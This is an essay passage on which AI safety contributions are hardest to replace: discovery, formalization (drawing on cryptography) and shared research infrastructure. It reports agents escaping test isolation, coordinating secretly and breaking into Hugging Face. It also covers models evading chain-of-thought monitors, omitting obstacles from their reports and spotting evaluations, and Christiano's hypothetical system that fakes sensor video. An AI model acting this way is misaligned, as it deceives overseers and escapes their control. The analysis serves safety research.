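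OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after the September incident. It resumed 11 days later, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In late September it also held back a finished update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorization and in how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later.

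These decisions fit the premise fairly well. Leaders saw a problem, waited at what OpenAI called great cost, and went ahead once they judged the safeguards sufficient. Dai fears that illegible problems will be missed at that point. GPT-6.1 is a less clear case, because a model that oversteps its instructions and describes its work badly is also a poor product.

OpenAI has released models despite other known problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the first version of Astra did better on alignment tests but was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading that monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It is also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, which is close to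 one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI knew about this problem when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, though it may well have improved on GPT-6.1 in this respect, and it added safeguards.

Anthropic changed its policy in the same direction in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Dai's commenters had described much the same competitive pressure.

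So legible problems sometimes delay deployment, but OpenAI's delays lasted weeks, or at most about two months. This weakens both halves of Dai's argument. If a known problem delays a system by a month, solving it in advance brings deployment forward by no more than a month. But making a hidden problem legible also delays deployment by only about a month, and the problem still has to be solved. Dai has also argued that short pauses may be worth surprisingly little, because AI can go wrong in many separate ways.

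Dai says he feels somewhat hopeless about making every problem on his list legible. He suggests it may be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, which makes it very risky to base decisions only on the ones they can. Nobody would have to discover the problems first. However, a leader who accepted this argument would have no obvious way to know when to stop waiting, and leaders who release models with known faults seem unlikely to delay a release because of unknown ones.

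### Problems that become obvious on their own

Early discovery matters much less if problems become obvious once systems are capable enough. One of Dai's commenters attributed this view to many researchers working on present-day systems, who might cite the release of ChatGPT or reports of psychosis among chatbot users. Christiano similarly expects most effective safety work to happen once systems are much closer to being dangerous, because researchers can then study real examples of deception. OpenAI describes a small case in which a failure appeared with greater capability. One of its models got around restrictions on outside access to finish a task, whereas earlier, less persistent models had given up.

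The July incident was a much larger case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged notes on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on the test as a primary cause and calls the incident a "warning shot". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also describe a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on the board. OpenAI could recognize the problem from the incident itself, without a theoretical argument.

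But the first message had appeared on the board on 12 May. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the board in late May, and saw some reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the service that carried the board. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling this response did not know about the board or what the agents' messages to one another meant. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

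People saw the signs about six weeks before the attack, but nobody judged them important enough, or managed to get the right people to see them, in time to stop it. Capable systems may make it easier to think of a problem, but they don't do the rest of discovery, which is judging that the problem matters and getting the right people to see it.

The underlying problem, reward hacking, was not new either. It occurs when an agent gets its reward in a way that its designers did not intend, and OpenAI illustrates it with the same boat race that Leike and colleagues rebuilt as a gridworld. After the attack, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never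 did. OpenAI could in principle have run a test like this on GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack, although the test's designers learned what to look for from the attack itself.

A warning is most useful before the event, which is the deadline in the earlier model. In August, OpenAI used a two-week pause to harden its research environments, so six weeks might have been enough to prevent the July attack if the right people had understood what the team saw in May. After the attack, everybody knew about the danger, and another warning would have added very little.

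Some failures might also give no useful warning. Christiano lists a "treacherous turn" among the known difficulties of his approach, in which a system that has behaved well causes trouble too quickly for anyone to detect or correct it. He considers its likelihood an open question. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. The case for early discovery is strongest for failures like these, because the first clear example may come too late to help.

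A warning is also easiest to dismiss before anything has happened. OpenAI tightened its controls after the attack, not in May. But it delayed parts of Astra's development, even though Astra had no part in the attack, because of how Astra might score against the "Critical" threshold. The company had already written down what would count as reaching it, so evaluators could check for it before anybody was harmed.

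## Formalization: stating a problem precisely or for the worst case

A written threshold such as OpenAI's "Critical" level is only one kind of formalization. Researchers use the word for three different products, and each lets other people do something different:

- A precise definition lets people who disagree about a proposal check it instead of arguing about what it was supposed to do.
- A worst-case statement asks for a solution that works under every assumption not explicitly ruled out. Anyone can then reject a proposal with one example of failure, without having to show that the failure is likely.
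- An impossibility proof shows that no design can meet every requirement, so researchers have to weaken one.

A problem can have one of these without the others. Cryptographers produced all three for encryption almost at once, so encryption is a useful precedent.

### How cryptographers defined a secret

The cryptographer Mihir Bellare, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable*, finds it amazing that people studied ciphers for 2,000 years without seriously asking what it means to break one. By the late 1970s, cryptographers had public-key encryption, in which each user publishes a method for encrypting messages to them and keeps the decryption method secret. This was supposed to make it hard for an eavesdropper to work out the message.

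*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) pointed out two gaps in this standard. A scheme that is hard to break for random numbers might be easy to break for English sentences, and an eavesdropper who can't recover a message might still learn something about it. The textbook chapter *Cryptography* quotes Goldwasser and Micali on the second gap from 1982, "A good disguise should not reveal the person's height". They wanted people to be able to play cards over the telephone, where learning just the suit of a hidden card would ruin the game.

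Their definition, semantic security, compares how well an eavesdropper does at two guessing games:

1. Somebody draws a message at random. The eavesdropper knows how likely each message is but sees nothing, and has to guess some fact about the message. The best strategy is to name the most likely answer.
2. The eavesdropper chooses any fact to guess. Somebody then draws a message, encrypts it and hands over the result before the eavesdropper guesses.

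The scheme is semantically secure if the eavesdropper can't do better with the encrypted message than without it. Suppose the message is a card from a full deck. An eavesdropper who sees nothing can guess the suit correctly 25% of the time. If seeing the encrypted card raises this to 30%, the scheme is not semantically secure, even if the eavesdropper can never name the card. "Can't" here means that the amount of computation needed for a worthwhile advantage must grow faster than any fixed power of a security parameter, which in practice sets the length of the key.

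This definition is also worst-case, because the scheme must protect every fact about every possible set of messages, whatever their probabilities. It implies that no public-key scheme can be semantically secure if it always encrypts the same message in the same way, because the eavesdropper can encrypt all 52 cards and see which result matches.

Goldwasser and Micali therefore allowed each message to have more than one encryption. In their scheme, the sender encrypts a 0 by squaring a random number, dividing by a large public number and sending the remainder. To encrypt a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by a published number before dividing. This number is chosen so that no square could leave the same remainder. The receiver can tell the two cases apart using the two secret primes whose product is the public number. Nobody knew an efficient way to do this without the primes, and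 Goldwasser and Micali proved that the scheme is secure if none exists.

This approach of defining a goal, designing a scheme and proving that the scheme meets the definition became known as provable security. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, estimated that it accounted for thousands of papers and about half of those at the field's top conferences. Other researchers removed some of the original assumptions. Goldwasser and Micali assumed an eavesdropper who only listens, but later schemes were designed to withstand an attacker who can also get chosen messages decrypted.

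*Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* (Goldreich, 2019) traces a more general idea to the same paper, that a scheme is secure if whatever an attacker gains by attacking it could have been gained just as easily without the attack. Earlier attempts to define security had tried to list every property a scheme should have. The new idea underlies zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing why, and methods that let people who don't trust one another compute a joint result.

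Definitions are useful to attackers as well. The US National Security Agency once proposed a scheme meant to keep messages private and safe from forgery. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another team also broke it straight away. Rogaway doesn't consider himself a skilled codebreaker, and thinks he succeeded because he understood the definition of what the scheme was supposed to achieve.

### Christiano's loop

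In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano tried to work on AI alignment in a similar way without yet having a definition. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends this way. The method must also be competitive, so that developers don't give up much usefulness by choosing it over an unsafe one. His research is a loop:

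1. Propose a training method.
2. Tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or fails to be competitive.
3. Add detail to the story. If it contradicts itself or something known about the world, drop it or repair it.
4. If the story survives, change the training method or find a new one, and start again.

If he can't find a failure story, he makes the method more concrete, which makes failures easier to spot. A fully specified method with no known failure story is ready to implement and test. If every method fails and he can't think of another, he tries to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible. He calls such an explanation a second "victory condition" because it would show which extra assumptions any working method needs.

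His first example is a system trained from human feedback. It sees the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings, as in RLHF. The system then searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly.

In Christiano's failure story, the system comes to understand the world better than its raters do. Some plans would give it influence that the prediction model represents but that people watching the videos can't see. It could use this influence to tamper with the cameras and show a convincing fiction. Since a fiction can look better than any future the system could actually produce, the search picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and fakes the video.

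Christiano then makes the story more specific. The system might change some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, or send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. If its task is to design a new computing cluster, it might corrupt the cluster's performance benchmarks. None of this contradicts anything he knows, so he rejects the method. He considers such a failure pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and he doesn't need a better estimate.

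Sometimes a failure story turns out to be impossible. Christiano considered another training method that searches for models of the world that a person can understand. In his first failure story for it, the AI predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. No AI could do this, because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it. But an AI could still use concepts that are simpler than a full simulation and unfamiliar to people, which would cause the same problem. The revised story held up, so he went back to looking for a better method.

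### Why a harder standard might be faster

A method that has to work in every plausible situation is harder to find than one that usually works, and may not exist. Christiano gives three reasons why looking for one could still be quicker. It is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. Researchers can use simple, extreme cases, because the method is supposed to work there too. They also don't need to know what future AI systems will look like or how soon they will arrive.

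One commenter accepted only the last of these. The commenter argued that a researcher has to consider every plausible story to show that a method works, and that a solution to a toy case may fail in a real one. This is a fair criticism of how quickly the loop can confirm a good method. It weakens Christiano's claim about speed less, because most proposals are bad and a single story is enough to reject one. He didn't expect a proof of safety. At best he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, followed by practical work on a far larger scale.

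Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that appears to work, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story of how it fails. The chance that such a strategy would be safe is a separate matter. He attributed his optimism mainly to a "soup of optimistic intuitions", including that researchers surprisingly often either solve a theoretical problem or learn why they can't. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

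Christiano admitted that his problem statement was "incredibly imprecise", since it doesn't settle what makes a story plausible or what a method may assume about the world. A commenter pointed out that under a loose standard of plausibility, the method has to handle anything physically possible, while under a strict one it only has to avoid the likely failures. Christiano replied that researchers didn't need to draw a firm line, since they could keep going until even the most plausible remaining failure was obviously implausible.

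He also compared his approach to early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how "someone learns something about your secret" and only gradually arrived at semantic security. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A computer scientist who claims that an algorithm is slow on a certain network can write down every connection in it, but nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world, so two careful researchers may never agree on whether a particular story counts.

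### Reasons to assume the worst

People often call failure stories like Christiano's far-fetched. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that the right reply depends on why someone is assuming the worst. His main reasons are:

- An opponent may be working against you. If ten people check an unaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find something they miss. It doesn't help that very few plans are dangerous, because the AI is looking for those few.
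- Most of the available options may be bad, even if nobody is choosing the bad ones on purpose. Anyone who finds this far-fetched disagrees about how common the bad options are, and that is what the two sides should discuss.
- You may want a solution that is as general as possible. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a scheme that survives this also works in easier conditions.
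- Your work may make the most difference if the situation is worse than you expect.
- Many small risks may add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the people who label an AI system's training data, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would happen 63% of the time.

The argument about where work makes the most difference can also support optimistic assumptions. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as progress on alignment increases. If the chance of disaster is p, a little extra progress reduces it in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress helps about 25 times as much at 50%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on situations worse than they expect, while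 someone who thinks it is very likely should work on situations better than they expect.

People can easily confuse an opponent with a bad set of options, and Shlegeris had recently noticed himself doing this. AI developers train a model with stochastic gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The algorithm isn't trying to produce a misaligned model, although a misaligned model may try to deceive its developers.

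Suppose a misaligned model has ten ways to get through a safety check. If its developers block nine of them, it uses the tenth, and they have gained almost nothing. Now suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 models, ten of which are misaligned and would pass the check. If the developers change the training so that nine of those ten can no longer arise, the chance of getting a misaligned model falls from 10% to about 1%. Treating the training algorithm as an opponent would lead them to dismiss this improvement because one misaligned model is still possible. The opposite mistake is to think that blocking nine of a deceptive model's ten strategies makes them 90% safe.

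Christiano rejects a training method if he finds one plausible way it could fail, even if it might work 99% of the time. He does this mostly because he wants a general solution, one that works whatever AI turns out to be like. This makes sense for that aim, but it is a poor way for a company to choose between two imperfect methods it could use this year, because the company needs to know how often each one fails.

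Cryptographers have found unrealistic pessimism useful for similar reasons. Rogaway describes a standard definition of security for a basic component of encryption, in which the attacker can ask for the encryption of any data. Real attackers can rarely do this, but researchers use the definition because existing components seem to meet it and because it makes other schemes easier to design and prove secure. An equally pessimistic definition that no component could meet would be much less useful, so it matters that Christiano's goal may be impossible.

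### The argument that formalization is the least replaceable

To formalize a safety problem, someone has to take the informal worry seriously and be able to do the mathematics. Suppose 5% of 1,000 researchers share a worry, 5% have the right mathematical training, and the two are unrelated. Only two or three people would have both. A funder could find 50 mathematicians and 50 worried researchers and still have almost nobody who could do the work alone.

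The people who know that a problem matters may not be the ones who can define it, as Rogaway's experience at IBM shows. The company's security architects were interested in a system called Kerberos, but none of them could adequately explain to him what problem it was meant to solve. Many theorists in his position might have concluded that there was no problem to define. Rogaway, who knew how to write definitions, decided to assume that the architects were not "nuts" and worked with Bellare to define the underlying problem, the secure distribution of temporary keys.

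Academic incentives may make such people even rarer. Christiano observes that most of theoretical computer science moves quickly past the stage where definitions are unsettled. He attributes this partly to the field's taste and its growing reluctance to do work that is hard to formalize, and adds that academics typically choose problems they expect to be tractable. Someone working on a known open problem can at least show colleagues why a solution would matter, but someone still looking for the right definition may have little to show until they find one that works, and perhaps not even then. Goldreich recalls that people didn't understand "Probabilistic Encryption" for a couple of years, and that most researchers took three years to understand the work on zero-knowledge proofs.

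Cryptographers have also left important goals undefined for a long time. They spent decades trying to encrypt messages and protect them from forgery at the same time, but nobody defined the combined goal until 2000. Rogaway thinks the main reason is that "nobody noticed there was anything that needed to be defined". Privacy and protection against forgery already had their own definitions, and people assumed they could just do both, but there are several ways to combine them and some don't work.

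*An Obsession with Definitions* (Rogaway, 2019) gives another example, garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao described in talks in the 1980s. They let two people compute a joint result from private data. One person scrambles the computation, and the other carries it out without learning what the intermediate values mean. More than a thousand papers used the technique, but about 25 years passed before Rogaway and his colleagues defined what it was supposed to achieve. Using the definition, researchers made the technique much faster and found that some papers had wrongly assumed it was safe against attackers who choose whom to corrupt as they go along.

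Bellare's 2,000 years are much weaker evidence of irreplaceability. Goldwasser and Micali's definition depends on a theory of which computations are feasible, and they described that theory as relatively young. Their work also built on public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had introduced only about six years earlier, in 1976.

### Competition once the problem is visible

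Theorists like well-posed problems and compete to solve them, so once enough of them know about a worry, if one doesn't formalize it, another might. The same history offers some support for this. Yao, and Manuel Blum with Micali, were defining what makes computer-generated numbers look random at nearly the same time as Goldwasser and Micali were defining secure encryption. Rogaway writes that no one paper is fully responsible for the idea of using definitions and proofs in cryptography. If Goldwasser and Micali had worked on something else, one of the others might well have defined secure encryption within a few years. Rogaway also credits three papers, one of them his own, with the definition of combined privacy and protection against forgery. The three may not have been independent, but they suggest that writing the definition was easier than noticing it was missing.

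Garbled circuits are a difficult case for this objection. Many mathematically skilled people knew about and used them, yet competition didn't produce a definition for about 25 years. According to Rogaway, researchers saw garbled circuits as a technique for solving other problems, so it didn't occur to them that the technique needed its own definition. Even when a worry or a method is well known, somebody has to notice that people don't yet have a clear statement of what they want.

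This makes formalization look more like discovery. Cryptographers already knew that messages should be private, but Goldwasser and Micali noticed that nobody had defined what secrecy meant. If noticing such gaps is the scarce step, training more mathematicians would do less to make formalizations replaceable than the argument about rare skills implies. It might help more to put theorists in regular contact with people who face the practical problem, as Rogaway was at IBM.

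Researchers also compete mostly over what to do with a definition once it exists. Two groups broke the National Security Agency's scheme almost immediately, so neither was essential. Goldwasser and Micali's successors wrote thousands of papers, and many of these researchers could probably have replaced one another. We can't tell from this how many of them would have written the original definition.

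### Precise statements of the wrong problem

A formalization can be exact and still not be what people need. In 2012, three cryptographers proposed a definition of secure encryption for senders who have to encrypt a message piece by piece because it is too long to hold in memory. By 2014, a dozen entries in a design competition claimed to meet it. But the definition effectively made the receiver store the whole message before reading any of it. Rogaway found it hard to think of a situation in which anyone would want this, and he and three colleagues published a replacement in 2015.

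Even good definitions usually start with mistakes. One of Rogaway and Bellare's definitions for key distribution required the attacker to do nothing more after trying to recognise a key. The computer scientist Charles Rackoff found an example showing that this restriction made the definition too weak for some uses, and removing it solved the problem. Rogaway thinks such errors don't greatly reduce the value of a good definition, because people eventually find and correct them if the definition is important.

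It is less clear that AI safety researchers would find their errors in time. When Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic, they discussed security proofs that fail to cover real attacks. Christiano expected that a theorist could usually describe the missing attacks without much effort, and that practical systems remained vulnerable mainly because people didn't care enough about security. This is reassuring only if someone looks for the missing attacks before the system is used. A cryptographer can publish an attack on a scheme before anyone adopts it, but some failures of a highly capable AI system might not become visible until after its developers deploy it.

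The risk of formalizing the wrong problem doesn't necessarily make a good formalization easier to replace, since a wrong one is not an adequate substitute. A bad formalization can also get in the way of a better one. Rogaway warns that established definitions are hard to criticise because criticism calls into question all the work that uses them.

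## Infrastructure: tools and data that let others work on a problem

Because so much work depends on shared tools and data, faults in them can be as hard to correct as faults in established definitions. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that between the 1960s and the 1990s, HeLa cells contaminated dozens of cell lines that biologists believed were distinct. All HeLa cells descend from one woman's cancer, so the mix-up made it harder to identify the mechanisms of different cancers. It did this much damage only because so many laboratories were using cells supplied by others.

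A tool or dataset becomes infrastructure when other people use it, whatever its maker intended. The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset came from research on a Native American community, which saw no significant fall in diabetes or obesity as a result. The data later entered a public repository, and machine learning researchers have since used it thousands of times as a "toy" task to test algorithms, as *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts. Releasing something good doesn't guarantee that people will use it. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examines 204 papers, in which two winners of a dataset prize appear six times each and another winner appears only once.

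Infrastructure takes several forms, and they are not equally easy to replace:

- A software library is code that other people call from their own programs, such as the libraries that interpretability researchers share. A good programmer can often rewrite a small one in weeks, but somebody has to keep updating it as the software around it changes.
- A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing systems. Most of the cost lies in gathering, labelling and checking the examples.
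- A released model is a trained network that other people can download, run and take apart. Only somebody with enough computing power to train the model can supply it.
- A test environment is a simulated situation in which a system acts and receives a score, like the gridworlds. The programming may be easy, but the builder has to decide what the score should reward.

### Details that the builder has to settle

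Researchers often compare their systems on a benchmark, a shared dataset used to measure progress. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes how benchmarks coordinate researchers around shared problems. Benchmarks also "formalize tasks", in the paper's words, because building one requires decisions that a prose description leaves open.

To build the off-switch gridworld, for example, Leike and colleagues had to choose numbers for how often the switch operates, how much reward an interruption takes away and how far the agent must go to prevent one. The sentence "an agent should not disable its off switch" doesn't specify any of these. Under their scoring, an agent that leaves the button that disables the switch alone averages 42 − 142p, where p is the chance of freezing, while an agent that presses it always gets 38. Pressing the button therefore pays off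 only when p is above about 3%. If Leike and colleagues had set p at 2% instead of 50%, an agent that cared only about its reward would have left the button alone, and the environment would not have revealed the problem.

Everyone who uses a tool inherits such decisions, including the arbitrary ones. Two teams that start from the same paragraph can therefore build environments that measure different things. The second environment may be a poor substitute for the first, or it may be better, since the second team can see what went wrong in the first.

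### Why a useful tool may go unbuilt

Suppose a tool would take one research group six months to build and would save 30 groups, including the builder, a month each. The field would gain 24 months of work overall, but the builder would lose five. Each group is therefore better off not building the tool unless somebody pays or rewards the builder.

This is the usual problem with a public good, which many people can use at once and which its provider can't easily withhold from those who contributed nothing. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) applies the argument to research materials. All scientists benefit if somebody checks that a cell line is correctly labeled, but whoever does the checking gets only a small share of the benefit. Scientists may even prefer that nobody look too closely at their published results.

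Without a central collection, biologists have to ask one another for cells. Furman and Stern point out that the discoverer may be reluctant to help someone whose experiments could undermine the original work. Laboratories also rarely have the best equipment for verifying cells, and they often leave shipping them to poorly paid assistants.

Looking after a shared resource earns little credit in machine learning either. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several East and West African countries. The practitioners worked in fields such as health and conservation, where a bad prediction can do serious harm. The researchers call data the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" aspect of AI. They describe "data cascades", in which early problems with data compound and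 cause harm later, and put their prevalence at 92%. They consider these cascades often avoidable, but because the harm is delayed and hard to see, someone who prevents a cascade may have no visible result to point to.

The work can also need more kinds of people than one research group has. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* lists data collectors, annotators and developers, often alongside database, legal and licensing teams. The paper's interviews concern applied projects from 2021 or earlier, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research today, although the incentive they describe does not depend on the application.

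Some research groups can't build the tools they need, even if they would get plenty of credit for doing so. A geography department was unlikely to launch its own satellite, and few academic groups can afford the computing power to train a large model. If a group wants to study a safety problem that appears only in large models, it has to wait until somebody with more resources releases one or gives it access.

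### Why somebody might build it anyway

A missing tool is usually much easier to notice than an unidentified problem. Researchers who want to run an experiment know what is stopping them and can tell funders. They can often say fairly precisely what the tool should do, particularly if somebody has already stated the problem formally, and the falling cost of writing software makes it easier for others to act on such a request.

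Companies that train AI models may need the same tools, because they have their own reasons to test their models. Once a company has written a test, it can release it at little extra cost. But in biology, Furman and Stern report that for-profit collections "cherry pick" materials that are cheap to store and likely to sell soon, most of which a major public collection already holds. A company may also build exactly what researchers need and then restrict its use.

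Demand is a poor guide to which resources to preserve when nobody yet knows what they are for. In the late 1960s, biologists found a bacterium called *Thermus aquaticus* in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park and deposited it in a public collection, though nobody saw a practical use for it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize in 1993. A collection that kept only what customers requested would have had little reason to preserve it.

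### How much shared resources increase research

People may use a tool because the underlying research was important, so the number of users does not show that sharing it made a difference. Three studies address this problem by looking at existing resources that later became easier to obtain.

Furman and Stern studied biological resource centres, which store cells and microorganisms, verify what they are and distribute them to scientists. The largest, the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia, took over three collections of cells for reasons unrelated to how much scientists were using them. Two research institutes gave up their collections because of funding pressures, and the scientist who ran the third changed jobs.

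Furman and Stern matched each of 108 articles that had described these cells with another article from the same journal and year, usually the one closest in subject, and compared how citations changed. The articles whose cells moved received 57–135% more citations than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical model. These articles were already getting more citations than their matches before the move, so a simple comparison afterward would have exaggerated the effect.

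Citations to the same authors' closely related articles rose too, so scientists do not seem to have merely switched from citing one article to citing a similar one. The increase also lasted, growing from about 40% soon after the move to more than 125% ten years later. MIT News reports a gain of 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones, where readers may have had more reason to want the cells verified.

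The cells were already publicly available before the move, so the collection's contribution was to make them easier to obtain and trust. This suggests that storage and checking matter a great deal, even though they are the dull parts of infrastructure. Similarly, a test environment in AI safety that its author no longer maintains may be available but hardly usable.

The second study concerns genetically engineered mice. DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering them, Cre-lox and Onco, and imposed strict conditions on academics. In 1998 and 1999, it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers could then fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee instead of buying costly licences and reporting to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

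*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 articles that had introduced mice of these two types with 2,041 articles about other mice, mostly "knock-out" mice, which academics had been able to use freely throughout. After the agreements, annual citations to the first group rose by 30% relative to the second. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

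Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had could easily be due to chance. New keywords also became 26% more common in the citing articles, which suggests people were using the mice for new purposes. In the final version of the study, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no sign that making mice cheap to use discouraged scientists from creating them.

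*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studied images of the Earth from NASA's Landsat satellites. In 1985, the US government handed the programme to a private company, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. A typical study of change over time covered three places and needed at least six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

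Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with far fewer good images than others. Nagaraj and colleagues divided the land into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had more good images than the median in 1985 with blocks that had fewer, since cheaper access should make more difference where there are more good images to buy. Articles per block per year tripled in the well-covered blocks relative to the others, and highly cited articles increased sixfold.

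These multiples are large partly because articles about any one block were so rare. The average block was the subject of 0.15 articles a year, and of a highly cited one about once in 500 years. The chance that a block had any article in a given year rose by about half, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect. As with the mice, newcomers did much of the new work. Articles by scientists who had not used Landsat before 1995 introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for articles that included an earlier user.

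Together, these studies are good evidence that sharing a resource can lead to much more research that uses it. They are weaker evidence that total research increases, since Murray and colleagues note that scientists deterred by the licences had worked on something else instead. All three studies measure the effect of gaining access to an existing resource, so they don't show how long it would have taken someone else to launch an equivalent of Landsat if NASA had not.

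### Who supplies datasets in machine learning

Datasets from a few elite institutions dominated machine learning research from 2015 to 2020, according to Koch (2023), which summarizes a study of 43,140 papers by Koch and colleagues. Over that period, researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. They also often adopted datasets made for a different task.

This concentration might mean that only a few institutions can build good datasets, in which case each is hard to replace. It might also arise because a benchmark is useful mainly because other people report results on it, so an equally good rival has little chance once one becomes the standard. In that case, the original might have been easy to replace just before its release, even if it has looked irreplaceable since. Similarly, when researchers adopt a dataset from another task, it could show that substitutes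 are plentiful or that people are making do with something unsuitable.

More recent figures each cover a single subfield and don't measure concentration among institutions. *LAND* (2026) reports that researchers in neuromorphic engineering, which takes its designs from the brain, cite about 14 datasets for each new one released. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* counts 172 datasets, of which 67% had already appeared elsewhere. Both fields depend heavily on reuse, but that could reflect either a shortage of people building datasets or a healthy supply of datasets that each serve many people.

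### The argument that infrastructure is the least replaceable

The case for infrastructure combines the effect of a shared tool with the builder's weak incentives:

1. A good shared tool lets many people do research that they would not otherwise do.
2. Its builder bears the cost but receives only a small part of the benefit.
3. Most researchers who could build it will therefore choose work that earns them more credit.
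4. Some of those who would build it anyway lack the computing power, engineering skill or legal access.
5. So if the person who is willing and able to build it does something else, an adequate substitute is unlikely to arrive soon.

The three studies support the first premise, though they concern biology and geography. The second premise is less certain, because builders can earn citations. Furman and Stern's results imply that scientists benefit from depositing their cells, since their own articles become better known. But the citations go to whoever first described the cells, not to the staff who keep them alive and uncontaminated. The argument is therefore stronger for maintenance than for the first release.

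The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the natural objection is that people tend to build tools that are noticeably missing. If hundreds of people want a tool, only one of them has to build it. If 200 groups want a tool and each has an independent 1% chance of building it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

However, the groups' decisions are not independent, because each would prefer that another group did the work. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and it can make a tool less likely to be built when more groups need it. Suppose a smaller tool takes one month to build and saves each group two months, so any group would rather build it than go without. Suppose also that the groups can't coordinate and that each builds the tool with the same probability. In equilibrium, building and waiting must be equally good for each group, which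 requires a 50% chance that nobody else will build it. With two groups, each waits half the time, and the tool goes unbuilt 25% of the time. With 20 groups, each waits about 96% of the time, and the tool goes unbuilt 48% of the time.

Real groups can talk to one another, notice after a year that nobody has built the tool, or ask a funder to pay for it. So the dilemma is more likely to delay a widely wanted tool than to prevent it forever. For the larger tool, which takes six months to build and saves each group one month, waiting won't help, and somebody has to change the incentives. Governments do this when they fund national collections of biological materials.

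Visible gaps can last for years. Landsat users faced high prices and a ban on sharing for a decade, and the images became free online only in 2008, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. Academics lobbied continuously for better access to the patented mice before DuPont signed the agreements. A gap can also become less visible, because researchers who move to other projects stop asking for what they lacked.

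These examples support the reply less than they seem to, because the obstacle in both was an owner who controlled something that already existed. Nobody controls the idea of a test environment for shutdown, and anyone dissatisfied with the gridworlds can write another. The comparison fits large AI models much better, because only the company that trained a model can release it or let outsiders examine it. A released model may therefore be much harder to replace than a short piece of safety software.

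Better evidence would come from requests for tools that did not yet exist. Researchers often mention missing tools in grant applications, public requests to software developers and the limitations sections of papers. One could collect such requests from a particular year and record how many led to an adequate tool, and how long that took. If most were met within a few months, the objection would be right about visible gaps. The reply would be right about them if many requests were still unmet five years later and people had been building inferior private versions in the meantime.

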